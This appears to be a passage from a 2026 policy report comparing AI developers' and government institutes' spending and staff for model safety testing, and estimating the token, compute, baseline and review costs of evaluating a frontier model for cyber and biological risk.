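xAI appears to have had the smallest team. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that two or three people had made up its safety team for most of 2025, citing people with knowledge of the company. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which listed on the stock market in June 2026, so its costs now appear in the accounts of a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

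### Published pay for evaluation roles

Job advertisements are the most reliable public source on pay, because the company sets the figures and applicants rely on them. Arab 48 reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was offering $200,000 to $250,000 a year to analysts who would test Claude's knowledge of nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber weapons. Anthropic wanted people who had experience in fields such as biology and explosives and could think like an attacker. The lowest salary in that range is slightly above the UK institute's maximum of about $195,000.

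Senior posts pay much more. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. This was one of the company's most senior safety jobs, so its salary is not typical of evaluators' pay.

Advertised salaries also leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. The Anthropic prospectus assumed a listing price of $74 a share, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and the shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November. Shares worth $100,000 at the assumed price would have been worth about $144,000 at that close. The price can also fall, but government posts offer no equivalent. No developer publishes the shares it grants to evaluators, so outsiders can only estimate their full pay.

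### How outsiders estimate the missing figures

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known comparison of developers' safety work. The institute collects public documents, sends the companies a questionnaire, and asks a panel of independent experts to grade each company in several areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

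The index is useful for comparing policies, but its grades don't show how much a company spends on safety or how many people work on it. Companies that publish a lot give the panel more to reward, so a small team that documents its work well may score better than a large one that keeps its methods private. Some companies don't answer the questionnaire, so the panel has to rely on what they have made public.

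Another approach is to count people. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated the staff of each organisation he listed as working on AI safety, and reached a total of about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety worldwide, including the teams at the large developers. A year later, an Anthropic spokesperson claimed that the company alone had hundreds of people working on safety. Both can be right, because McAleese was counting specialists in a research field, while the spokesperson included anyone who assesses risks or fixes weaknesses. Counts like his are also likely to be too low for large companies, where not all staff have public profiles or job titles that mention safety.

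A third method is to count the names in author lists. Developers release many new models with a technical report or a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, and some of these documents name the contributors. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 grouped contributors by type of work, including evaluation, so readers could count the names under that heading. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 people without identifying the evaluators, so readers cannot count them.

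Even a well-organised contributor list does not show how much time each person spent. If 60 people are listed under "evaluation" and each spent a quarter of the year on it, they amount to 15 full-time equivalents, and counting names overstates the team fourfold. Lists can also understate the team by omitting contractors, outside testers and the engineers who keep the test systems running. The overcount is probably larger, because a major release draws in people from all over a company.

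The figures for Anthropic suggest that it spends roughly $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion a year on safety, or 1% to 3.5% of its operating expenses, which were running at about $34 billion a year in the first half of 2026. This estimate assumes that 200 to 900 people work on safety and that each costs $400,000 to $500,000 a year, which is twice the advertised salary to allow for benefits and overheads. Staff would then cost $80 million to $450 million a year, on top of the $360 million to $710 million for computing.

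This estimate covers evaluation, alignment, interpretability and some safeguards together. It leaves out shares, payments to outside testers and most security spending, and the company's computing bill is growing fast, so the true figure is more likely to be above the middle of the range than below it. The largest uncertainty about staff is that Anthropic says "hundreds" instead of giving a number. A number would improve the estimate more than any further study of the accounts.

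### What developers leave out, and the case for publishing it

No developer publishes its yearly spending on evaluations, the size of its evaluation team in full-time equivalents, or how its safety staff are divided between evaluation, alignment, safeguards and security. Developers also don't disclose what they pay outside testers, how many evaluators leave each year, or how many staff hours went into testing a particular model.

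*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for publishing more, though it covers only computing. Each company would log every computing job in a database, recording the hours used, the type of work, the user, the chip and the model. The company would adjust the hours for how powerful each chip is, classify each job as capability research or something else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing in normal times and 20% once the industry has agreed to slow down.

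The main purpose is to let outsiders check such a slowdown, but the same log could show how much computing goes to evaluations. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, for example by relabelling its work. With stricter auditing, they think the error could be kept to about 6%. That is accurate enough to detect a fall from 66% to 20%, but much less useful for checking a safety budget. If research takes two-thirds of Anthropic's computing, a safety budget of 6% of research computing is only about 4% of the total, which is smaller than an error of 6 percentage points.

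Developers' main argument against openness is that details about their research could help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data and interviews so they could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to tell readers which ones depended on hidden evidence.

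Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

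McCandlish's argument is strong for the methods that make research faster, which METR studied, but much weaker for staff numbers. Knowing that Anthropic had 80 evaluators would not help a rival train a better model. A rival might use staffing information to infer which risks the company takes most seriously or to recruit its people, but a single total for the whole team would help very little with either.

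A better objection is that published figures can mislead or create bad incentives. If investors and governments compared safety budgets, a company could raise its figure by counting ordinary security work as safety or by running large experiments of little value. If they compared the share of computing power spent on safety, a team that found a way to run the same test with less would look worse. The lack of a common definition of safety spending makes these problems more likely.

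These problems call for better definitions. Companies also have some freedom in deciding what counts as research and development in their accounts, but investors still find that figure useful because auditors check it and the rules change little from year to year. Developers could start with an annual count, taken on a fixed date, of full-time-equivalent staff whose main job is evaluating models. They could let an outside group with the kind of access METR had confirm the count without naming anyone.

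## How large is the gap once like is compared with like?

In 2026 the UK institute has about five times as much money as the US centre. Anthropic alone probably spends five to fifteen times as much on safety as the UK institute's whole budget. But the UK institute probably has more technical staff than Anthropic has people testing models for dangerous abilities, so the gap depends heavily on whether one compares budgets or people.

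### The figures in dollars for 2026

Calendar 2026 is the closest match to a common year. The UK's 2026/27 and US fiscal 2026 each have nine of their twelve months in it, and doubling Anthropic's figures for January to June gives a yearly rate. The pound was worth about $1.34 in October, based on the conversion of £120 million to $161 million in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The table uses an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. A rate 10% higher or lower would change the EU figure by about $1 million.

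| | Money in 2026 | Staff | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | $80 million | More than 100 technical staff | Planned budget, before the October increase |
| US centre | $15 million | 20 to 30, all roles | $10 million appropriation plus half the loan; staff estimated |
| EU AI Safety unit and its contractors | $8 million to $13 million | About 20 technical staff in the unit | Estimates |
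| Anthropic, all operating expenses | $34 billion | About 5,300, all roles | First half of 2026, doubled |
| Anthropic, safety | $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion | "Hundreds" | Estimated money; company's description of staff |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | Not published | About 15 | Press figure from September 2025 |

We have to use Anthropic to represent the other developers because only Anthropic has both detailed accounts and a published figure for the share of its research computing that goes to safety. The next table gives the four ratios.

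| Ratio | UK institute | US centre | EU safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's budget to this body's | 1 | 5.4 | 6 to 10 |
| Anthropic's total spending to this body's budget | 420 | 2,300 | 2,700 to 4,200 |
| Anthropic's estimated safety spending to this body's budget | 5 to 15 | 27 to 80 | 30 to 150 |
| This body's staff to the Frontier Red Team | about 6 | 1.3 to 2 | 1.3 |

At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of the UK institute's annual budget in about 21 hours and the US centre's in about four. Anthropic's operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025 were about 143 times the £66 million planned for the UK institute in 2025/26. The ratio has since tripled, almost entirely because Anthropic grew, so comparisons with its total spending go out of date within months.

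An older comparison, Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, gives the EU's range some outside support. It took the EU AI Office's initial budget from a think tank and assumed that it covered five years, because no one had given a period. If that budget was the €46.5 million that Transformer reported, apparently from the same think tank, it comes to €9.3 million a year. That is near the middle of the €7 million to €11 million estimated for the safety unit and its contractors, although the two sums cover different parts of the office.

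### Is the US budget one-eighth of the UK's?

The US centre's $10 million a year is "about one-eighth" of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That is correct for the £60 million ($80 million) that DSIT (2025) planned for 2026/27. Mint used the previous year's figure of £66 million, which makes the US budget closer to one-ninth.

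Other outlets have given different ratios from the same facts. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute's funding at "almost six times" the US centre's. Transformer counted half of the US centre's $10 million loan, and £66 million, converted to dollars, is 5.9 times $15 million. The New York Times reported £360 million in British funding, about $480 million, alongside the $10 million the US centre would receive in one year. Dividing one by the other gives 48, which is far too high because the British sum covers several years.

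The Associated Press published its story on 8 November, two weeks after HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million for the UK institute. The Treasury did not say what period that money covers, so the new ratio depends on how fast the institute spends it. The table shows the UK budget as a multiple of the American one. The £90 million column assumes the increase is spread over four years, and the £120 million column assumes two.

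| US centre's money | UK £60 million | UK £66 million | UK £90 million | UK £120 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, appropriation only | 8.0 | 8.8 | 12 | 16 |
| $15 million, with the loan | 5.4 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 11 |
| $27 million, requested for 2027 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

For 2026 the second line is the better measure, since the loan also paid for testing. One-eighth therefore slightly understates the US centre's relative budget for 2026, but it may soon overstate it, because the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. If Congress keeps the appropriation at $10 million while the British increase takes effect, the US centre will have between a twelfth and a sixteenth of the UK institute's budget. Even with the full $27 million, it would be further behind than under the UK's old plan.

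The staff ratio is harder to check. Transformer wrote that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. Comparing the UK institute's technical staff, about 100 people, with about 30 US staff in all roles would match that ratio. So would comparing the UK institute's total staff, roughly 250 in August 2025, with about 80 at the US centre, but 80 is close to the size of NIST's whole AI programme, and $15 million would not pay for that many people. If the US centre has 20 to 30 staff, the UK institute has about ten times as many in total. This only weakly supports the budget gap, because the estimate of 20 to 30 is itself based on the US centre's budget.

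### Would matching the UK's share cost the US $850 million?

The Institute for Progress makes the gap look much larger by adjusting for the size of each government. It claims that the US would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it spent the same fraction of its "total government budget" as the UK does, but its published text does not show the calculation.

UK public spending was £1,360.1 billion in 2025/26, according to HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026* (2026), so the institute's £66 million was 0.0049% of it. US federal outlays were $7.01 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to Traders Union's *U.S. federal deficit reaches $1.246 trillion in fiscal 2026 through May*, and the same share of that would be $340 million.

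Newer figures hardly change the answer. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) estimates outlays of $7.54 trillion for fiscal 2026. That may be slightly high, since The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reported $6.8 trillion for the first eleven months, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Using the $7.54 trillion estimate with the £60 million budget and the UK's planned spending for 2026/27, the result is $319 million. In its *public finances*, the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, expects somewhat higher UK spending of £1,449 billion, which would lower the result to $312 million.

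The Institute for Progress probably divided by a much smaller British total. The UK Treasury's limit on departments' day-to-day spending was £496.7 billion in 2025/26, excluding investment, debt interest and most social security. Dividing £60 million by that limit and applying the share to US outlays gives almost exactly $850 million.

| UK institute's budget | UK spending used as the base | US outlays | Result |
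|---|---|---|---|
| £66 million | All public spending, £1,360.1 billion | $7.01 trillion | $340 million |
| £60 million | All public spending, £1,419.3 billion (plan) | $7.54 trillion | $319 million |
| £66 million | Department limits including investment, £639.8 billion | $7.01 trillion | $723 million |
| £60 million | Department limits, day-to-day only, £496.7 billion | $7.01 trillion | $847 million |

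This is an inference from the numbers, and another combination could give a similar result. If it is right, the calculation compares a narrow British total with a broad American one, because US outlays include pensions, health insurance for the elderly and interest on the debt. The closest American equivalent to the British department limits is discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which is about a quarter of outlays. Comparing discretionary spending with the £639.8 billion would give only $160 million to $180 million.

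The first two lines also don't compare like with like, because British public spending includes local government, while federal outlays leave out what American states and cities spend from their own taxes. Including that spending would raise the $340 million figure, but total US spending would have to be $17.5 trillion, two and a half times federal outlays, to bring it to $850 million. Even with the October increase, a British budget of £90 million to £120 million would correspond to about $480 million to $640 million, still below the claimed $850 million.

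Even a correct share of government spending is a poor guide to what the US centre needs, because testing a given model takes about the same work in a large country as in a small one. Estimates based on the work required are much lower. The Institute for Progress itself estimated $84 million for a fully equipped centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing, at $67 million to $155 million a year plus a one-time setup cost of $155 million to $275 million.

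The Institute for Progress also described its $84 million as on a par with similar organisations. That was close to the UK institute's $80 million, but it would be about 50% to 70% of the UK budget once the October money arrives.

### How the gap changes with a developer's safety share

No developer publishes its safety spending, so any ratio to a government testing body's budget depends on an assumption about what share of the developer's total spending goes to safety. The table uses three assumed shares for a developer that spends $12 billion a year, close to Anthropic's total for 2025.

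| Assumed safety share | Safety spending | Multiple of the UK institute's $80 million | Multiple of the US centre's $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $120 million | 1.5 | 8 |
| 3% | $360 million | 4.5 | 24 |
| 10% | $1.2 billion | 15 | 80 |

Anthropic's safety spending is probably 1% to 3.5% of its operating expenses, so the first two lines are more realistic. A 10% share is plausible mainly for a company that counts most of its security work, or the moderation of its products, as safety. At Anthropic's 2026 spending rate of $34 billion, even 1% is $340 million, or about four times the UK institute's budget.

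A developer that spends $12 billion would spend less on safety than the UK institute only if safety made up less than 0.67% of its spending. For one that spends $34 billion, the threshold is 0.24%. xAI may well have been below the threshold for most of 2025, when it reportedly had two or three people on its safety team. The October increase raises the threshold. With £90 million to £120 million a year, the UK institute would have at least as much money as the developer on the first line of the table.

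Safety spending also covers much more than testing, and the gap in testing alone could be small. If evaluations use between a tenth and half of Anthropic's safety computing, they cost it between $36 million and $360 million a year in computing. If the UK institute spends half its budget, $40 million, on testing, Anthropic's figure would be between slightly less than that and nine times as much, before adding any salaries. The range is wide because neither organisation says how much of its money goes to tests.

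### Why the staff gap can run the other way

The UK institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had about 15 researchers a month later. The institute's team was about six times as large, while Anthropic's total spending was more than a hundred times the institute's.

The lead is smaller than it looks, because many of the institute's technical staff study alignment, control or the influence of AI on people's opinions. If only a third of them tested models, the ratio would be two to one. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team is closer in scope, since it does both testing and alignment research. It had 30 to 50 people in August 2024, about half as many as the UK institute had a year later. Anthropic, by contrast, has "hundreds" of people who assess risks or fix weaknesses, which is between two and nine times the institute's 100 technical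 staff.

A developer can have fewer testers than a government institute and still spend much more on testing, because total spending is the number of testers multiplied by the spending per tester. The next table compares the UK institute with a hypothetical evaluation team of 50. Each member costs $450,000, and the team uses a quarter of Anthropic's safety computing, based on the midpoint of the estimated range.

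| | UK institute | Invented evaluation team | Team as a multiple of the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Cost of those people, with overheads | $39 million at most | $22.5 million | 0.6 |
| Everything else | $41 million at least | $134 million, all computing | 3.3 |
| Total | $80 million | $156 million | 1.9 |
| Total per person | $0.8 million | $3.1 million | 3.9 |

The team has half the people but nearly twice the money, because computing makes up 86% of its costs. A researcher can start a hundred runs of a test almost as easily as one, so a developer with plenty of chips can do many more experiments without hiring anyone. It can also borrow engineers who built its computing systems for other purposes and aren't counted in the evaluation team's headcount. A government body needs some of its own technical staff for that work.

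Hiring alone would therefore leave most of the gap open. Likewise, more computing would not give a small developer team the range of expertise that a hundred specialists can have.

### What distorts the money ratios, and in which direction

Pay differences make the spending gap look somewhat larger than the difference in work. The UK institute's 100 technical staff cost at most $39 million, assuming they all earn the maximum salary of £145,000 and that pensions, employer taxes and overheads double the cost of each. At the developer's rate of $450,000 each, they would cost $45 million. Adding the $6 million difference to the institute's budget lowers the ratio of Anthropic's safety spending to that budget only slightly, from between 5 and 15 to between 4.6 and 14. If the staff earn only half the maximum on average, the ratio falls to between 4 and 11. Including pay in shares would make a bigger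 difference, but the estimate of Anthropic's spending already excludes it.

The price of computing can make the budget gap look smaller or larger than it is. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on computing for paying customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, so each dollar of sales cost it about 15 cents in computing. A government tester who paid the normal price would need nearly $7 to buy what the company's own evaluators can use for $1, so the gap in how many experiments each could run would be wider than the gap in money. If the developer gives testers free access, the state body's budget doesn't include the value of that access, and the gap looks too wide. The UK institute's priority access to national computers, which other budgets pay for, has the same effect.

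The same price difference affects developers' gifts. If Anthropic's contribution of up to £100 million to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab consisted entirely of credits, providing them might cost the company about £15 million in computing. Counting them at face value would greatly overstate what Anthropic spends on public safety work.

A state body's budget includes grants to outside researchers, so comparing budgets makes the gap in testing look smaller than it is. The AI Security Institute reports at least £15 million in grants, which is 8% of its budget if paid out over three years and 25% if paid out in one. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's institute all back the UK institute's Alignment Project, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so a contribution from Anthropic could be counted twice, as British grant funding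 and as the company's own safety spending.

Planned budgets also overstate what state bodies spend. NIST committed only 75% of its AI appropriation in 2025. If the US centre used the same share of its $15 million budget, it spent about $11 million. Anthropic's safety spending would then be 36 to 107 times as much, compared with 27 to 80 times the full budget.

Labelling, by contrast, can make the gap look larger than it is. Developers have good reasons to describe ordinary product work, such as protecting customers' accounts or stopping a chatbot from giving rude answers, as safety work. If a third of Anthropic's estimated safety spending were such work, the rest would be about $270 million to $800 million, or three to ten times the UK institute's budget.

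The largest distortion is probably that one state body has to examine many developers, while each developer tests mainly its own models. Suppose the UK institute covers five developers equally. Its $80 million is then $16 million for each, and Anthropic's safety spending is 25 to 75 times as much. But that goes too far, because the institute can use the same test on every company's model. If *s* is the share of its budget that goes on such common work and *n* is the number of developers, the money that benefits the testing of any one developer is:

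$80 million × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If half the budget goes to common work that 
counts in full for every developer, and the rest is split among five developers, the budget for each is $48 million and the gap is 8 to 25 times. Each new developer widens the gap slightly, but the figure can never fall below $40 million, the half spent on common work. Staff are harder to share, since two companies may release models in the same week and an expert can read only one set of transcripts at a time. Dividing the institute's 100 technical staff among five developers gives 20 for each, not far from the 15 on Anthropic's team.

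## What does it take to test one frontier model thoroughly?

On the illustrative assumptions used below, testing one frontier model in depth across four risk areas takes about 77 person-weeks of evaluators' time and between $85,000 and $510,000 of computing, for a total of roughly $0.7 million to $1.1 million. Studies with human participants cost extra, and the largest public one in a biology laboratory cost $1.9 million. A bigger budget pays for more attempts and more staff, but it doesn't extend the time developers leave between finishing a model and releasing it, which is usually days or weeks.

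### One-off and recurring costs

Some of the work serves every later model, while the rest starts again with each release.

| Input | Work that testers can reuse | Work that each new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describing who could cause harm, and how | Checking whether new abilities change the picture |
| Tasks | Building the tasks and the scoring | Replacing tasks that models have mastered |
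| Human baselines | Timing people on the same tasks | None, until the tasks change |
| Elicitation | Software for running a model as an agent | Adapting prompts and tools to the model |
| Repeated runs | Almost none | Computing for every attempt |
| Transcript review | Tools for searching transcripts | Reading and interpreting them |
| Expert judgement | Setting thresholds for concern | Deciding whether the model crosses them |

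A threat model sets out who might use an AI system to cause harm, which steps they would need to complete and where the system could help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do laboratory work with the help of AI models. We can learn little from their results about whether the same models could help a team of experts design a new weapon. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), expects studies of expert teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and new research has no established procedure to measure success against.

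Building the tasks can cost millions. METR estimates the cost of LAB-Bench, a large set of biology questions, at $2.9 million, and that of the smaller Virology Capabilities Test at $0.4 million. The cost per model depends on how long the questions stay useful. LAB-Bench costs $97,000 per model if it is informative for 30 models, but $580,000 if models master it after five releases. The shorter life is more realistic for question sets, since models now master most of them within months. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and a test can't help rule out danger once a model beats the experts on it.

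One mathematics test began to lose its value within two months, an extreme case given that the Institute for Progress expects most tests to last for years. On 1 September 2026, the research group Epoch AI published 68 hard problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Later models may be trained on those solutions, so a quarter of the set had already become less useful as a test.

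Realistic simulations of computer networks are expensive too. The UK institute's simulated networks have had no defenders to notice an intruder. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests now need active defenders, which makes them much more complex and costly to build and makes the results depend on the defenders' skill. Testers who use human defenders also have to pay them for every run.

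### Human baselines

A human baseline records how well or how quickly people do the same task. Without one, testers can't tell how much time a model has saved an attacker.

Collecting human baselines can cost far more than running the model. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, frontier models complete tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. Suppose a suite has 70 tasks that each take a skilled person five hours, and three people attempt every task at $100 an hour. The baseline would cost $105,000, while five model attempts at every task, at 3% of the human cost, would cost $5,250. But testers pay for the baseline only once, so if they use it for 30 models, it costs $3,500 per model, which is less than the $5,250 for running each one.

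Human baselines for long tasks are also less reliable than they look. METR times people on tasks in order to measure how long a task AI can complete. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that these people had an incentive to drop tasks on which they were stuck, and mostly had to stop after eight hours. METR averaged only the successful attempts, which leaves out the slowest people, so the times for hard tasks are probably too low.

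Nobody completed the contributor's task during the baselines. METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for their honesty, but such an incentive could push estimates up. Paying a fixed fee would remove the incentive at little cost, but it is much harder to find several people who are able to finish a 20-hour attack and free to try.

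### Elicitation and token budgets

Evaluators have to decide how much work to allow a model in each attempt, usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rough scale: an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A tight limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

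With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete narrow cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, at an estimated success rate of 80%. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours at the same success rate. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated the models about sevenfold on this measure.

For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 398 tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with generous limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working memory filled up, their software replaced the older material with a summary. The models could submit answers repeatedly. The researchers ran every task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right and five times without, which makes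 3,980 runs for each model.

McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that worked the same way for every model, so their scores are a lower bound on what the models can do. To find out what a determined attacker could achieve, testers also have to tailor the prompts and tools to each model, which takes engineers' time at every release.

More tokens don't help on every task. On a set of hard medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. Gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. Even there, each further gain takes more tokens than the last. The UK institute found that each doubling of the token limit on cyber tasks added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about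 5.4 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, another 20 points would take about 650 million tokens per attempt.

### What a set of runs costs

The computing bill for a test is the product of five numbers:

run cost = tasks × attempts × configurations × tokens per attempt × price per token

The UK institute's suite has 71 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The model can therefore use at most 17.75 billion tokens (71 × 5 × 50 million) in one configuration, which is one way of setting it up, such as a particular prompt and set of tools.

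Multiplying that token count by a developer's list price would overstate the cost, because agents reread the same material many times during a long run and developers usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, at the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A full-length run therefore cost at most $1.20 per million tokens. Using that price for every attempt gives an upper limit of $21,300 for the suite, while the average cost per run gives $3,550.

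| Plan for the 71 tasks | Runs | At $10 a run | At $60 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 attempts, 1 configuration | 355 | $3,550 | $21,300 |
| 10 attempts, 3 configurations | 2,130 | $21,300 | $127,800 |
| 100 attempts, 3 configurations | 21,300 | $213,000 | $1,278,000 |

Ten attempts with three configurations is a reasonable plan for a thorough test. Testing one model this way in four risk areas, with suites of this size, would cost between $85,000 and $511,000.

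The $10 average comes from models released up to November 2025, and newer ones may cost much more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. If that continued for a year, an average run would cost $30 to $180, and the smallest plan in the table would cost $10,650 to $63,900. It also found that the price of any given level of performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Last year's abilities are therefore cheap to test for, but a state testing body is usually interested in the newest model.

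Other published costs vary widely. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs with nine models, or less than $2 a run, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). But running one frontier model once through GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, can cost $2,829 before any discount for reused text. In a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold, so the choice of set-up can affect the cost more than the choice of model.

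Testing at the limit of what models can do is expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a run in which five models each had one attempt at each of 68 Erdős problems, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Only GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved any. It solved two, and its run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. With further attempts and larger limits it solved five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per problem solved.

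The complete run must have used about $37,000 of computing, nearly twice the planned $20,000. OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra, so the testers' software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts which appeared to stop at $300 had really used $545 to $572. They therefore counted only solutions that cost no more than $300 at the true prices. Errors of this size are easy to make when a tester receives a model before release, because prices may not exist yet.

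### What repeated attempts show

A model that fails every attempt may still be able to do the task. Suppose it has the same chance *p* of success each time and fails *n* times in a row. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*. The table adds what the attempts would cost for the 71-task suite at $10 a run.

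| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Cost for 71 tasks | Cost for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $3,550 | $50 |
| 10 | 26% | $7,100 | $100 |
| 20 | 14% | $14,200 | $200 |
| 100 | 3% | $71,000 | $1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $213,000 | $3,000 |

Testers commonly make five attempts at each task, but a model that fails all five may still have a success rate of almost half. Testers can reserve another 95 attempts for the few tasks where even a low success rate would be alarming, at a cost of about $1,000 per task.

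Testers are least able to repeat attempts on very hard tasks. In its further work on the Erdős problems, Epoch AI made 172 completed attempts at 56 problems, about three per problem, without solving any of them. After three failures, the upper bound on the success rate for a single problem is still 63%. A model could fail three times on a problem it can sometimes solve, since Astra solved two other problems in only one of three attempts each.

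The margin of error is also wide when a model succeeds. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%. An attacker would need an average of 15 attempts per success at the bottom of that range and one or two at the top. Ten attempts showed that the model could carry out the attack, but not how reliably. Narrowing the margin of error to 10 percentage points either way would take about 80 attempts.

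The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier version's success rate. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. A second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of progress, because the earlier version never completed it and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

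Counting completed steps gives more information per attempt than recording only whether the whole attack succeeded. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 completed no full attacks, so counting only those would have scored it zero, the same as a model that failed at the first step.

Repeating a test can't make up for weak elicitation. No model the institute tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A thousand attempts with a limit of 10 million would probably all have failed, and the formula would have given a reassuring upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. That bound would apply only to attackers who also stopped at 10 million tokens.

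Extra attempts also can't replace extra tasks. Suppose a model always solves half of the 71 tasks and never solves the others. Its score of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way as an estimate of its success on cyber tasks in general. That margin is the same whether the model gets 5 attempts per task or 500, and only new tasks would reduce it.

### Reading transcripts and judging results

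Testers have to read transcripts, the full records of what a model did, to find out why it failed. The earlier version of Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The test therefore gave little evidence about its skill at attacking industrial equipment.

Reading transcripts takes much more staff time than starting the runs. If an evaluator spends half an hour on each transcript, reading all 355 from the smallest plan takes 178 hours, or more than four working weeks. Reading the 2,130 from the thorough plan takes 27 working weeks for a single risk area.

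AI can do part of this work. McFadyen and colleagues used a separate model to grade some answers and stop attempts that had begun to repeat themselves. If a model picked out the tenth of transcripts most worth reading, the reading would take less than three weeks instead of 27. Evaluators would still have to check a sample of the rest, because a model can miss the same trick that the original scoring missed.

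Some results need expert grading, which takes a lot of work. A computer can confirm that an agent has broken into a server or that a proof is correct, but it can't confirm that a plan for growing a virus would work. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in First Proof, a project that gives AI systems unpublished mathematical problems, thirty referees assessed 39 solutions from four systems, with two or three referees for each solution. That makes between 78 and 117 reviews for ten problems, and the organisers have to repeat the work for every new system. But the referees could recognise a mostly correct argument that an automatic check would have rejected.

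Experts can also be wrong about what a score means in practice. Before the results of the biology trial came out, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of novices to complete the main tasks with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

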